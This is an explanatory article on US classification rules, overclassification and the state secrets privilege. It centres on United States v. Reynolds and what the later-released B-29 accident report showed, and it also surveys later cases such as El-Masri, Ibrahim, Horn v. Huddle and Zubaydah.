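# Security claims used to shield institutions from accountability: overclassification and state secrets

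## What is a security secrecy claim, and who checks it?

An institution makes a security secrecy claim when it says it must withhold information because releasing it would endanger people or a country. Governments make such claims about spies, weapons and military plans, and companies make them about the workings and weaknesses of their products. Many are sound. Some have hidden illegal acts, blunders or embarrassing facts, and many more have covered material that nobody had a good reason to hide. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where the rules on official secrecy are public and officials, judges, commissions and private litigants have argued over them for decades.

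### The classification system

Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret because its release could damage national security. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs nuclear weapons information, and Congress has legislated on some other parts of the subject. Presidents have made most of the remaining rules through executive orders, which direct government agencies and need no vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010) lists twenty such orders since 1940. The latest still governed the system in August 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). That office, part of the National Archives, oversees classification across the government.

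*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must belong to one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must also determine that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and must be able to identify or describe that damage.

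The three levels of classification depend on how much harm the information's release could cause: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official also sets a date or event that ends the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for a few especially sensitive subjects.

Classification therefore depends on the word "damage", which is loosely defined. Steven Aftergood, who for many years directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, noted in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (2013) that the order defines national security as national defence or foreign relations, and damage simply as harm to them. Officials must be *able* to describe the harm they expect, but they need not do so. An order that President Nixon issued in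 1972 gave examples of what would justify a Top Secret marking, such as armed hostilities against the United States or its allies. Later presidents dropped the examples. In 2008 the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, studied how those agencies classified information and found no common understanding of what the levels meant.

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. In fiscal year 2024, agencies reported 1,661 officials who could make that decision. Derivative classification happens when someone later writes a memo, slide or email that repeats or draws on the secret and carries over the marking. People with a security clearance can generally do this. Many of them work from an agency's classification guide, which states what is secret, at which level and for how long.

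Almost all classification decisions are derivative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) gives the last government-wide counts, from 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing the figures because the agencies' data were so poor. One careless original decision, or one vague line in a classification guide, can spread into thousands of documents written by people who never asked whether the secret was worth keeping. Of nine guides the office examined in 2024, eight fell short of some requirement, and three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user.

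To read a classified document, a person needs both a security clearance and a "need to know". A clearance is an official finding, after a background check, that a person is fit to handle secrets up to a given level. Need to know means that the person's official work requires the particular information. Someone with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot read every Top Secret file, and the executive branch decides who needs which information. Journalists, historians and people suing the government usually have neither a clearance nor a need to know.

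### Other ways to withhold

Classification also limits what the public can obtain on request. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, subject to nine exemptions. The first covers records that an agency has properly classified under an executive order. A requester who is refused can argue in court that the records were not properly classified, and a judge may read the disputed pages in camera, that is, in private and usually without the requester's side present. Obama's order lets an agency classify a document even after someone has asked for it, provided that a senior official takes part and considers each document individually.

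Agencies also restrict large amounts of unclassified information. In Frontline's 2006 interview *Steven Aftergood*, Aftergood explained that in most cases any government employee could stamp a page "For Official Use Only", and cited an estimate that agencies had more than sixty such markings. The government has since tried to combine them into one category, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), while a separate label, Sensitive Security Information (SSI), covers transport security. Anyone can still file a request for marked documents, but the markings mean that a reporter who might have had an answer in an afternoon has to wait weeks or months.

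In a lawsuit, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In the same interview, Aftergood complained that officials had begun using the privilege to end entire cases when they might have withheld single facts. In *If in Doubt, Classify*, Aftergood (2008) wrote that indiscriminate use of this privilege, and of other executive claims to confidentiality, has the same debilitating effects as overclassification. Reforming the classification rules alone would still let officials use these claims to withhold information.

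Companies can keep information secret more simply than the government can. US law protects business information as a trade secret if it has economic value because it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private firms, and one of its exemptions covers trade secrets that firms give to agencies. A company does not need an official's approval in advance or have to show that disclosure would be dangerous. When it cites security as its reason for silence, it is often giving a reason that the law does not require and that nobody is responsible for checking.

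### Why the claims are hard to check

Judging whether releasing a document would do harm requires knowing what it contains, who already knows it, and what an adversary could do with it. The institution that wants to keep the document secret knows much more of this than an outsider does. Even an honest institution can't fully prove its case in public, since doing so would reveal the secret. The outsider therefore gets a general description of harm from the party with an interest in secrecy, and a false description can sound just like a true one. *Security Classification of Information* makes a related complaint that officials too often find it easy to claim "special, inside knowledge" in public debate on security policy.

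The dispute over the total US intelligence budget shows how a secrecy claim is made and checked. In 1997, after Aftergood sued, the government disclosed the figure, $26.6 billion. It published the total again in 1998 but refused in 1999, when George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, declared under oath that disclosure would damage national security. He reasoned that foreign governments would infer from a requested increase that Washington thought its intelligence programmes insufficient, and from a requested cut that it thought them more than adequate. A federal district court accepted this argument, and the government did not authorise another disclosure until 2007.

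Tenet's argument was not absurd. Aftergood acknowledges that the 1999 lawsuit sought both the budget request and the sum appropriated, which was more than the earlier disclosures had contained. But by 2013 the government was routinely publishing both figures. The court could not independently measure the harm Tenet described. It had a sworn statement from the official responsible for intelligence, and judges are reluctant to overrule such an official on that subject.

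Legislators have more power to demand documents, but not much more independence. *Secrecy and Accountability in U.S. Intelligence* (Aftergood, 1996) quotes Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee, on how its staff were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". She said that about a dozen full-time budget staff covered intelligence programmes for both houses of Congress, could normally review a programme at most once a year, and left the great majority of continuing programmes unscrutinised. Aftergood argued that in farming or health policy, reporters, trade journals and advocacy groups do much of the oversight and report their findings to Congress. Secrecy removes that help from intelligence oversight, which needs it most. The staffing figures are thirty years old, but Congress still tends to defer. A bipartisan commission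 recommended in 1997 that Congress put the classification rules into law, and the Knight First Amendment Institute was still asking for this in 2026.

The executive branch checks its own secrecy claims, but on a small scale. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office inspected five agencies, read 161 classified documents, and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure reflects paperwork errors more than needless secrecy.

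A separate appeals panel, with members from the State, Defense and Justice departments and other bodies, can overrule an agency that refuses to declassify a record. Aftergood's *Reducing Government Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2009) reports that the panel had consistently overturned classification in most of the documents that came before it. People choose which refusals to appeal, so the result is weak evidence about classified records in general. It does show that other officials with full access, many of them from security agencies, often disagree with the agency that made the claim. The paper concludes that Obama's rule against classifying when there is "significant doubt" about the need achieves nothing if only the classifier's own doubt counts.

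The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000, can only advise. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board asks for the release of seventeen interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents had received about al-Qaeda, all from the records of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission wanted these records made public, but they were still classified more than two decades after the attacks.

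### Genuine, bureaucratic and political secrecy

If outsiders can rarely see the evidence, it helps to be clear about what they suspect. In the same 1996 paper, Aftergood divided government secrets into three kinds, drawing on a remark by former CIA head William Colby about "good secrets", "non-secrets" and "bad secrets".

Genuine national security secrecy protects information whose release could do identifiable damage. Some secrecy is necessary. A government that exposes a confidential source may get that person killed and will find it harder to recruit the next one. A government that publishes the design of a nuclear weapon cannot take it back. Obama's order exempts human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from the usual time limits. The risk of careless release came up again in July 2026, when President Trump said that an official, Pulte, could declassify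 whatever he wanted. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, quoted a former official who said that hacking tools, relations with foreign governments, and lives were at stake.

Bureaucratic secrecy comes from the tendency of all organisations to limit what outsiders learn about them. Aftergood judged that it accounted for most of the billions of classified pages then in government files. The paper's example is the CIA's 1995 refusal to release its budget figures from as far back as 1947, even though releasing them could not plausibly harm anyone and hiding them offered no political advantage.

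Political secrecy is the deliberate abuse of classification for political advantage, regardless of the actual threat. Aftergood thought it the smallest of the three kinds of secrecy but the most dangerous to political life. He cited MKULTRA, a programme in which the CIA experimented on people without their knowledge, as an extreme case. His estimates of size were one expert's judgment rather than a count, and they may be out of date. The Federation of American Scientists later wrote of "growing political abuse" of the system.

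Aftergood conceded that the lines between genuine, bureaucratic and political secrecy are not clear. The paper treats the secrecy of the then-current intelligence budget as political abuse, because it limited debate about priorities, and the secrecy of the 1947 budget as bureaucratic habit. A CIA official might have called the secrecy of the then-current budget genuine, and Tenet later swore that it was.

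The division supports a distinction between overclassification and concealment, which people often blur when arguing about secrecy. Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the standard, or classifying it at too high a level or for too long, whatever the motive. It includes both bureaucratic and political secrecy. Concealment is narrower and covers only secrecy that someone chose at least partly to hide wrongdoing, error or embarrassment, which Obama's order forbids. Aftergood's later article gives the example of a 2004 Senate Intelligence Committee report in which censors blacked out the price that Iraqi agents had agreed to pay for aluminium tubes, though the same report gives it nine pages later as $17.50 each. One of those two decisions was wrong, but it is hard to see what anyone could have been covering up.

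Officials do sometimes use secrecy to conceal unlawful conduct. In *Illegal Secrets*, Condon (2014) pointed to their strong incentive to do so, and argued that the law on public access does not adequately settle when a government may keep its own illegal acts secret. This is hardest to settle when one file contains both a real secret and evidence of a crime, because the agency can truthfully defend classifying the file and still benefit from keeping the crime hidden.

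Charges of overclassification and concealment also need different proof. A reader with the document can prove overclassification by checking it against the classification standard. To prove concealment, the reader must also show why someone classified the document, and the records that would reveal the motive may be secret too.

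## What did the withheld report in United States v. Reynolds contain?

Outsiders can occasionally compare a security claim with the document it covered, as in *United States v. Reynolds*, the 1953 state secrets case. The US Air Force had refused to show its report on a fatal plane crash to three widows who were suing the government, or even to the judge hearing their case. The report became public in the 1990s. In it, Air Force investigators described the aircraft as unsafe to fly and wrote almost nothing about the secret equipment on board.

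### The crash and the lawsuit

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off from Robins Air Force Base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment, with nine crew members and four civilians aboard. An engine caught fire, the plane went into a spin, and it broke up near Waycross, Georgia. The crash killed six of the crew and three civilian engineers: Albert Palya and Robert Reynolds of the electronics company RCA, and William Brauner of the Franklin Institute, an RCA subcontractor. The engineers had been working on Project Banshee, a guidance system meant to let pilotless aircraft fly long distances and bomb precise targets.

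The reporter Barry Siegel used court files and Air Force records to reconstruct the flight and the lawsuit in two newspaper articles from April 2004. John H (2004) reposted the first on an aviation forum in *B-29 Articles in LA Times last week*. The second is *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*, from the Los Angeles Times.

The widows sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for negligence much as they could sue a private person. In January 1950 their lawyer, Charles Biddle, asked in writing whether the government had prescribed any changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating or reduce the risk of fire. Government lawyers answered "No". Siegel's first article shows from the accident report that this answer was false.

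Biddle also asked for the report itself and the surviving crew members' statements to investigators. The government refused, at first for a reason unrelated to military secrets. In a letter of 24 July 1950, which Maris (1951) quotes at length in *Reynolds v. United States*, the Secretary of the Air Force explained that accident reports had to stay confidential so that investigators could collect all the facts and prevent further accidents. The district judge, William Kirkpatrick, had already rejected a version of this argument on 30 June. He had also remarked that the government was not claiming a state secret.

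At a hearing on 9 August, the government filed a formal claim of privilege from Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force. He repeated the argument about accident prevention and added that the plane and those on board "were engaged in a confidential mission of the Air Force". He also said that the plane had carried confidential equipment and that any disclosure of "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would harm the Air Force. The Supreme Court later quoted him as writing "highly secret mission", but the appeals court in 1951 and the government's lawyers in 2006 both gave the word as "confidential".

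Reginald Harmon, the Air Force's senior lawyer, swore in a separate affidavit that the Air Force could not hand over the report "without seriously hampering national security, flying safety" and the development of secret military equipment. He offered to let Biddle question the three surviving crew members, at government expense, about anything except classified matters.

Kirkpatrick tested the limits of the government's argument with a hypothetical case in which a mail truck hit a taxi and the Attorney General declared that evidence about the collision would imperil the country's whole military position. He asked whether a court would have to accept that claim. Thomas Curtin, arguing for the government, said it would, because the decision belonged to the executive branch alone. According to the Los Angeles Times, the privilege has since protected, among other things, the records of a government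 mail truck involved in an accident.

In September Kirkpatrick ordered the government to produce the documents so he could read them privately. When it refused, he ruled that its negligence was established, and he later awarded the widows $225,000 in total.

The government appealed and lost again in December 1951. Judge Albert Maris, writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that military secrets were privileged but held that a judge had to decide whether a document contained any. He argued that judges were public officers with constitutional duties as great as those of department heads, and that officials could trust them to read sensitive documents in private. The government could also privately give a judge any background needed to understand the danger. Maris warned that the Air Force's broader claim, covering all internal accident investigations, was a small step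 from withholding records "merely because they might prove embarrassing to government officers".

### The Supreme Court's test

On 9 March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed those rulings by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds*. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the majority, declined to decide whether department heads could withhold any document when they judged that to be in the public interest, as the government had argued. He relied instead on a narrower privilege for military secrets, which he called "well established in the law of evidence". History News Network's *The Los Angeles Times Mistakenly Traces the History of State Secrets* is therefore right that the case did not invent the privilege, but it did give the courts a procedure for applying it, which they still use.

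Only the government can claim the privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and then make a formal claim. The judge must decide whether the circumstances justify the claim without forcing the government to reveal the secret. Vinson borrowed this method from the rule against self-incrimination. A witness who refuses to answer a question does not have to prove that the answer would be incriminating, because the proof would reveal the answer. Instead, the judge considers the question and the context in which it was asked.

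For military secrets, the judge asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. If the circumstances alone show such a danger, the judge should accept the claim without insisting on seeing the document, even privately.

The judge should examine the privilege claim more closely when the other side has a strong need for the evidence, and less closely when it could prove its case another way. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, "even the most compelling necessity cannot overcome the claim of privilege", so a person with a sound case and no other evidence can lose the case.

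Vinson readily accepted the claim in *Reynolds* because the country was preparing for its defence, new electronic devices gave air power much of its value, and this plane had gone up to test one. He wrote that there was "certainly" a reasonable danger that the report would refer to the equipment. He considered the widows' need weak because they had not taken up Harmon's offer to let them question the survivors. He also held it against them that nothing suggested the equipment had caused the crash, since this meant they should have been able to prove their case without touching on secrets.

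The same point could support the opposite conclusion, because if the equipment had played no part in the crash, much of the report was likely to concern other things. A judge could have checked this in an hour or two of reading. Vinson wrote that judicial control over evidence could not be left to the "caprice of executive officers", but he did not explain how a judge's private reading would endanger the secret, or discuss whether Finletter had read the report before claiming privilege. Justices Black, Frankfurter and Jackson dissented, substantially for the reasons Maris had given.

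Vinson also did not address Kirkpatrick's reasons for thinking interviews were a poor substitute. The survivors worked for the defendant and were subject to military authority. More than eighteen months had passed since the crash, and the report might contain technical clues that meant nothing to a layman. When Biddle asked the government to describe the plane's trouble in detail, it replied only that pressure in one engine had dropped at around 18,500 or 19,000 feet.

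The Supreme Court had sent the lawsuit back to Kirkpatrick, and Biddle now questioned the surviving crew members. He told the widows in April 1953 that the secret equipment had played no part in the accident and that nobody had switched it on. In June, before Kirkpatrick could reconsider the privilege, the two sides settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award. Biddle wrote to Phyllis Brauner that he had hated to settle and thought they could have won substantially more by continuing, but that something might have gone wrong.

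### What the report contained

The report became public in the 1990s, as the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher says in Nieman Watchdog's *The state secrets privilege is too easy to abuse*. The Air Force changed its regulations in 1996 to open all its accident reports through 1955, according to a notice on a website that sold copies of them. Boston 1775's *A Modern Claim of Privilege* (2012), a history blog's summary of Siegel's later book, wrongly dates the declassification to 2000. The families found the report in February of that year, when Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father Albert died, searched the internet for "B29 + accident" and came across the site. She paid $63 for 220 pages and 15 photographs. The Brauner family had twice requested records of the crash under the Freedom of Information Act and had received blacked-out documents.

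The report describes how the crew lost control of the aircraft. The No. 1 engine lost pressure as the plane climbed. When the pilot tried to shut it down, he pressed the button for the No. 4 engine by mistake. The copilot thought he had restarted No. 4, but investigators later found it still in the shut-down position. By then No. 1 was on fire, and the flames soon spread along the left wing.

The investigators also found that the Air Force had ignored two technical orders issued in May 1947, more than a year before the crash. These required mechanics to fit the engines with shields against overheating to remove a "definite fire hazard". Because mechanics had not done this work, the plane could fly only under a special release, which somebody had signed. The investigators concluded that the plane "is not considered to have been safe for flight". It had spent more time in maintenance than in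 the air, and on one flight in June 1947 the crew had turned back after 20 minutes because of malfunctions.

Standard procedure also required an emergency briefing for the crew and the civilians, but nobody gave one. Eugene Mechler, the only civilian who survived, later wrote to Loether that he had not known where to find the escape hatch in the bomb bay wall.

According to *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B 29 crash*, the investigators could not positively determine what started the fire. They thought breaks in part of the engine's exhaust system were the likely source, and that the failure to follow the technical orders "may have" made the fire worse. The report would have given the widows strong evidence of carelessness, but they might still have had to argue about how far that carelessness had caused the deaths.

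The report contains very little about the secret equipment. Loether had hoped to learn about her father's work and was disappointed to find only a mention of people removing secret equipment from the crash site. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the records mention "secret electronic gear" without detail. The records do identify the unit in charge, the 3150th Electronics Squadron, and note that its projects needed aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above. Newspapers had already reported in 1948 that the plane was on a secret mission to test secret electronic equipment.

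### The attempt to reopen the case

In February 2003 Patricia Herring, Robert Reynolds's widow, and the children of the other two engineers went back to the Supreme Court, represented by Biddle's old law firm. They argued that the government had obtained the 1953 ruling by fraud. They asked for a writ of error coram nobis, a rare order that corrects a mistake in a court's own earlier proceedings, and for the $55,000 the widows had given up in the settlement, plus more than fifty years of interest. The justices refused the request in June without giving reasons.

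The families then sued in the federal district court in Philadelphia, which dismissed the case in 2004. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal the following year. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Ruggero Aldisert (2005) wrote that to reopen a final judgment, the families had to show by "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence" that an officer of the court had committed an intentional fraud, directed at the court itself, and that the fraud had deceived the court. Because the families accused Finletter and Harmon of making false statements under oath, Aldisert held that the families also had to prove perjury. A statement is not perjury if it is true under a reasonable interpretation.

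Much therefore depended on what "its" meant in Finletter's objection to disclosing information about "its operation or performance". The families took it to mean the secret equipment, while the government took it to mean the plane. The report contained almost nothing about the equipment but a great deal about the plane. Aldisert found the government's reading more natural, since a plane has a mission and a piece of equipment does not. He added that the widows' lawyers had read the sentence the same way in their Supreme Court brief half a century earlier. On that reading, Finletter had told the truth and there was no fraud.

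Aldisert did not need to decide whether the few details about the squadron and its aircraft were sensitive. He said a court would owe the government some deference on that question, because it is nearly impossible to know which small facts would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

When the families asked the Supreme Court to review this decision, the government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Clement, Keisler et al., 2006) argued that the workings of a military aircraft were themselves sensitive in 1950. It quoted the district court's view that "B-29 glitches, and technical remedies" could compromise national security in the wrong hands. The details about the squadron might also have led an adversary towards Project Banshee.

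Clement and colleagues denied that the Air Force had set out to create a new privilege by deceit. In 1952 the government had mainly argued that the executive could withhold whatever it thought necessary, and had devoted only a few pages to the claim about military secrets. The widows could also have pressed their need for the report after 1953, but they chose to settle. The lawyers warned that no judgment involving classified information would ever be final if declassification allowed old cases to be reopened. In May 2006 the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

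### Did the Air Force lie?

Fisher and Siegel both reject the government's account. Fisher (2008) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the executive branch had made misrepresentations in *Reynolds* and misled the courts. In his *Nieman Watchdog* article, he writes that Finletter referred to the secret equipment and to the accident report but never clearly stated that the report discussed the equipment. A judge who had not seen the report would naturally connect the two, as Vinson did. Fisher also faults the justices, who could have let the widows' award stand or had the report examined in camera, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of his book on the case.

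In 2003, Solicitor General Theodore Olson argued that officials had never said the report itself contained military secrets. They had worried that related papers might, including a letter about the crash from an RCA executive. Siegel points out that the letter mentioned Project Banshee only vaguely and was not what the two sides had been fighting over. Remote-controlled aircraft were also publicly known, since the military had flown one over Washington in January 1947 with journalists on board to advertise the technology.

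Olson's argument is also hard to reconcile with Harmon's affidavit. Harmon swore that giving the widows the investigators' findings would seriously hamper national security, and he did not mention related papers. His statement is defensible only if the B-29's engine troubles were a military secret in 1950. They may have been in part, since an enemy could learn something from a list of an aircraft's faults and the attempts to fix them. But these bombers had been having accidents around the world for years, as Biddle complained at the time, and by October 1951 the Soviet Union had its own version of the B-29 and had dropped an atomic bomb from it. The government's lawyers conceded in 2006 that they knew of no sign that earlier B-29 engine fires had been classified at the time of the trial.

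Some evidence suggests that the Air Force had a motive to conceal the report. Seven weeks after the crash, the RCA executive, Frank Folsom, wrote to the head of the Air Force that his engineers had received no emergency briefing and that the plane had a long history of poor performance. He asked for the accident report and hinted that RCA's staff might stop flying in military aircraft. By then the Air Force had its investigators' findings, which confirmed his concerns. It replied in February 1949 that there was "no question regarding safety procedures" and that it could not give him a copy. The Air Force therefore had good reason to keep the report out of court, since it contradicted what the Air Force had just told an important contractor.

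The order of events is also suspicious. The government claimed a state secret only after a judge had rejected its first reason for withholding the report and pointed out that it had made no such claim. The new claim may have been a pretext, or the lawyers may have lost on one ground and looked for another. Curtin told Kirkpatrick that he had not known what the flight was for when he made the first claim, which might also explain the false "No" about engine modifications. That answer is the clearest untruth in the record, but Aldisert judged only the statements of Finletter and Harmon.

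The refusal to let Kirkpatrick read the report also has an innocent explanation. The government was arguing that the executive's decision bound the courts, and handing the document to a judge would have undermined that position. The refusal also did not avoid liability at first, since Kirkpatrick responded by treating the government as negligent. Wilson Brown, the families' lawyer, eventually concluded that the government's advocate in 1952 could not have known what was in the report. Nobody has shown whether Finletter or Harmon knew what it contained.

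The report proves carelessness in maintaining the plane and preparing its passengers, and it shows that the Supreme Court accepted a security claim that no judge had tested. It makes a deliberate lie plausible but does not prove one. Lawyers disagree on how much this matters for the privilege. Kate Martin of the Center for National Security Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the truth of the original facts was irrelevant to the privilege, since courts often decide cases on facts that later prove wrong. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, replied in effect that the justices had used those facts to show that the government could be trusted.

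The report's contents matter because the dispute in *Reynolds* was about who should check a claim of secrecy, though Martin is right that a false claim in one case does not make military secrets less worth protecting. In the summer of 1950, Biddle had proposed that the judge read the report and withhold anything that ought to stay secret. Judge Kirkpatrick could have removed the few lines about the squadron and its equipment and given the widows the pages about the engines, or heard the Air Force explain in private why releasing those pages would be dangerous too.

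## How closely do courts check state secrets claims?

Judges can still read a disputed document in private before deciding whether the government may withhold it, as Kirkpatrick tried to do in 1950. The Supreme Court has never required this, and judges vary in how closely they look. Some have dismissed suits over kidnapping and torture before the two sides exchanged any evidence. Others have let cases proceed and found a clerical mistake or a false statement behind the secrecy.

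### From the claim to the ruling

A department head must still make the formal claim that *Reynolds* requires, a condition that *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) describes as easy to meet. The government can make the claim at any stage, even before anyone has asked for a document. In a lawsuit between private parties, the government has to join the case to make the claim.

The US government made a state secrets claim in a private lawsuit in 2014, after the Greek businessman Victor Restis sued an advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, for accusing him of illicit trade with Iran. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Private Lawsuit Jeopardizes State Secrets, US Says*, the agency behind the claim did not identify itself or disclose its reasons, and it asked the court to dismiss the whole case. A judge did so in 2015.

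The judge starts with sworn declarations. A public one describes the information in general terms, and the government can add a classified one that only the judge reads. In May 2025, for example, Secretary of State Marco Rubio claimed the privilege in a suit by Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had deported to El Salvador by mistake. Rubio (2025) listed the kinds of information the claim covered, such as the content of talks with the Salvadoran government and the names of the officials involved.

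The judge then applies the *Reynolds* test, and may ask for the documents themselves if the plaintiff badly needs them.

"In camera" review can mean that a judge privately read the documents themselves or only the government's declarations about them, so the phrase can make the check sound more thorough than it was. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, a suit over the surveillance of Muslims in California, the trial judge wrote that he had relied heavily on the government's in camera materials, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*. Elsea and Liu add that he considered officials' declarations but did not examine the underlying evidence.

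Once a judge accepts the claim, the effect on the lawsuit depends on how much the case relies on the secret. Sometimes the judge excludes the evidence and the case continues without it. The judge may also be able to redact a document and release the rest. Some courts resist partial release because of the "mosaic theory", which holds that an adversary can piece together a secret from details that look harmless separately, and that judges can't reliably tell which details matter.

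A plaintiff who cannot make a basic case without the secret evidence loses the claim. In *Halkin v. Helms*, people who accused the National Security Agency of intercepting their international communications lost for this reason.

The plaintiff also loses if the secret would have given the defendant a valid defence. In *Molerio v. FBI*, a job applicant accused the FBI of rejecting him because of his father's socialist connections. The FBI replied that its reason was lawful but secret. The appeals court examined the reason in private, agreed with the FBI, and ruled against the applicant. Courts can also dismiss an entire case when the secret is so central that any trial would risk exposing it. A covert CIA officer who accused the agency of racial discrimination lost his suit this way.

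The government has more incentive to withhold evidence when it is being sued than when it is prosecuting someone. Fisher points out in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that if the government won't give a criminal defendant the evidence used against him, it must drop the charges. When someone sues the government, withholding evidence can win it the case.

### The Totten rule

The *Totten* rule bars some lawsuits before any question about evidence arises. It comes from an 1876 case in which the heirs of William Lloyd, a Union spy in the Civil War, sued for the $200 a month that President Lincoln had promised him. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was itself a secret, so no court could hear a suit about it. In 2005 the court applied the same rule to two people who said that they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War and that the agency had broken its promises to them.

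In 2011 the court extended the rule beyond cases about spies. The government had accused the defence contractor General Dynamics of breaking a contract, and the company had a plausible defence that it could not present without revealing stealth technology. The court refused to help either side and left both "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door", so secrecy limited the government's claim as well as the company's defence.

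Courts apply *Totten* based on the subject of the lawsuit and *Reynolds* based on what particular evidence would reveal. Fisher argues that *Totten* should stay narrow because a spy who makes a secret agreement cannot expect a court to enforce it. This reasoning does not apply to people who say the government wiretapped or abducted them, since they never agreed to secrecy. Courts have mostly handled their suits under *Reynolds*, but they can still dismiss a case at the outset if they find the secrets too central to it.

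### The rendition suits

Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said Macedonian police seized him at the end of 2003 and handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan, held him there for months and then left him in Albania. He sued George Tenet, the former CIA director, and several companies. In *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of his suit.

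Journalists and European investigators had already described the CIA's practice of extraordinary rendition, which means moving a prisoner to another country without legal process. The judges held that a trial would have had to go beyond these public accounts. El-Masri would have needed to prove who ran the operation and how, and the defendants could not have answered him without revealing the same details. The court also rejected his proposal to let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence in private.

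In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that El-Masri had proved his account beyond reasonable doubt. The court was judging Macedonia's conduct, so it did not need to decide which Americans were responsible, but it was able to establish what had happened to him without the CIA's files.

Five other men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that they accused of planning the CIA's rendition flights. The Bush administration joined the case to claim the privilege. The Obama administration kept the claim and asked for dismissal on the pleadings, before any evidence had come in, which a LexBlog post noted with surprise. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* by six votes to five. Every judge who had read the government's classified claim agreed that it covered some genuine secrets. They disagreed over whether the men might have proved their case from public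 evidence, and the dissenters would have let them try.

### A wrongly completed form and a misled judge

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, tried to board a flight in January 2005 and learned that the government had put her on its no-fly list. She sued. In April 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the state secrets privilege, swearing that disclosing the information she wanted could cause "significant harm to national security", as The Intercept (2014) reported. The case still went to a five-day trial before Judge William Alsup.

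Alsup (2014) gave Ibrahim part of what she had asked for in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. He found that she posed no threat to national security and was on the list because FBI agent Kelley had misread a form. Courthouse News quotes his finding that Kelley filled it out "exactly the opposite way from the instructions". The mistake spread to other government databases and contributed to the State Department's decision to revoke her visa.

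The evidence that Holder used the privilege to hide the mistake is mixed. Kelley discovered his error only when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him, eight years after he made it, and nothing in the ruling shows that Holder knew of it when he signed. Just Security also points out that Alsup read the classified material behind later visa refusals and found that it came from a source unconnected with the form. The government may therefore have had something genuine to protect. But if Alsup had dismissed the case when Holder asked, Ibrahim might never have learned why she was on the list.

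*Horn v. Huddle* provides clearer evidence of deception. Richard Horn, the Drug Enforcement Administration's representative in Burma, accused the CIA's station chief and the senior American diplomat there of illegally listening to his telephone in 1993. Horn proposed using criminal courts' procedures for classified evidence. Judge Royce Lamberth refused and dismissed the suit in July 2004, writing that the privilege "is absolute", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

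An appeals court revived part of the case in 2007. Lamberth then learned that the CIA had let him go on believing the station chief was undercover after lifting the chief's cover in 2002. The deception came to light only because the case was still being litigated five years after Lamberth had dismissed it. In 2009 he ruled that a CIA lawyer had committed a fraud on the court, a finding the *Reynolds* families had failed to obtain. The government settled with Horn for $3 million.

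### The Supreme Court in 2022

The CIA captured Abu Zubaydah in Pakistan in 2002, mistakenly believing he was a senior member of al-Qaeda, and interrogated him at secret sites abroad. He wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a site in Poland. The Supreme Court let the government block their testimony in *United States v. Zubaydah*, as Kurup (2022) explains in *Supreme Court Rules in United States v. Abu Zubaydah*.

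The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the site's location was widely known, but the US government had never confirmed it. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that confirmation by CIA insiders differs from speculation in the press, and that foreign intelligence services might stop cooperating if the US government broke its promises of secrecy. Six justices voted to end the case. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location was privileged but would have let Zubaydah seek testimony about his treatment that did not name the country.

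Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented. The events were twenty years old, and officials had published reports about them. Close Guantánamo quotes him as saying that ending the suit might spare the government modest embarrassment, "but respectfully, we should not pretend it will safeguard any secret".

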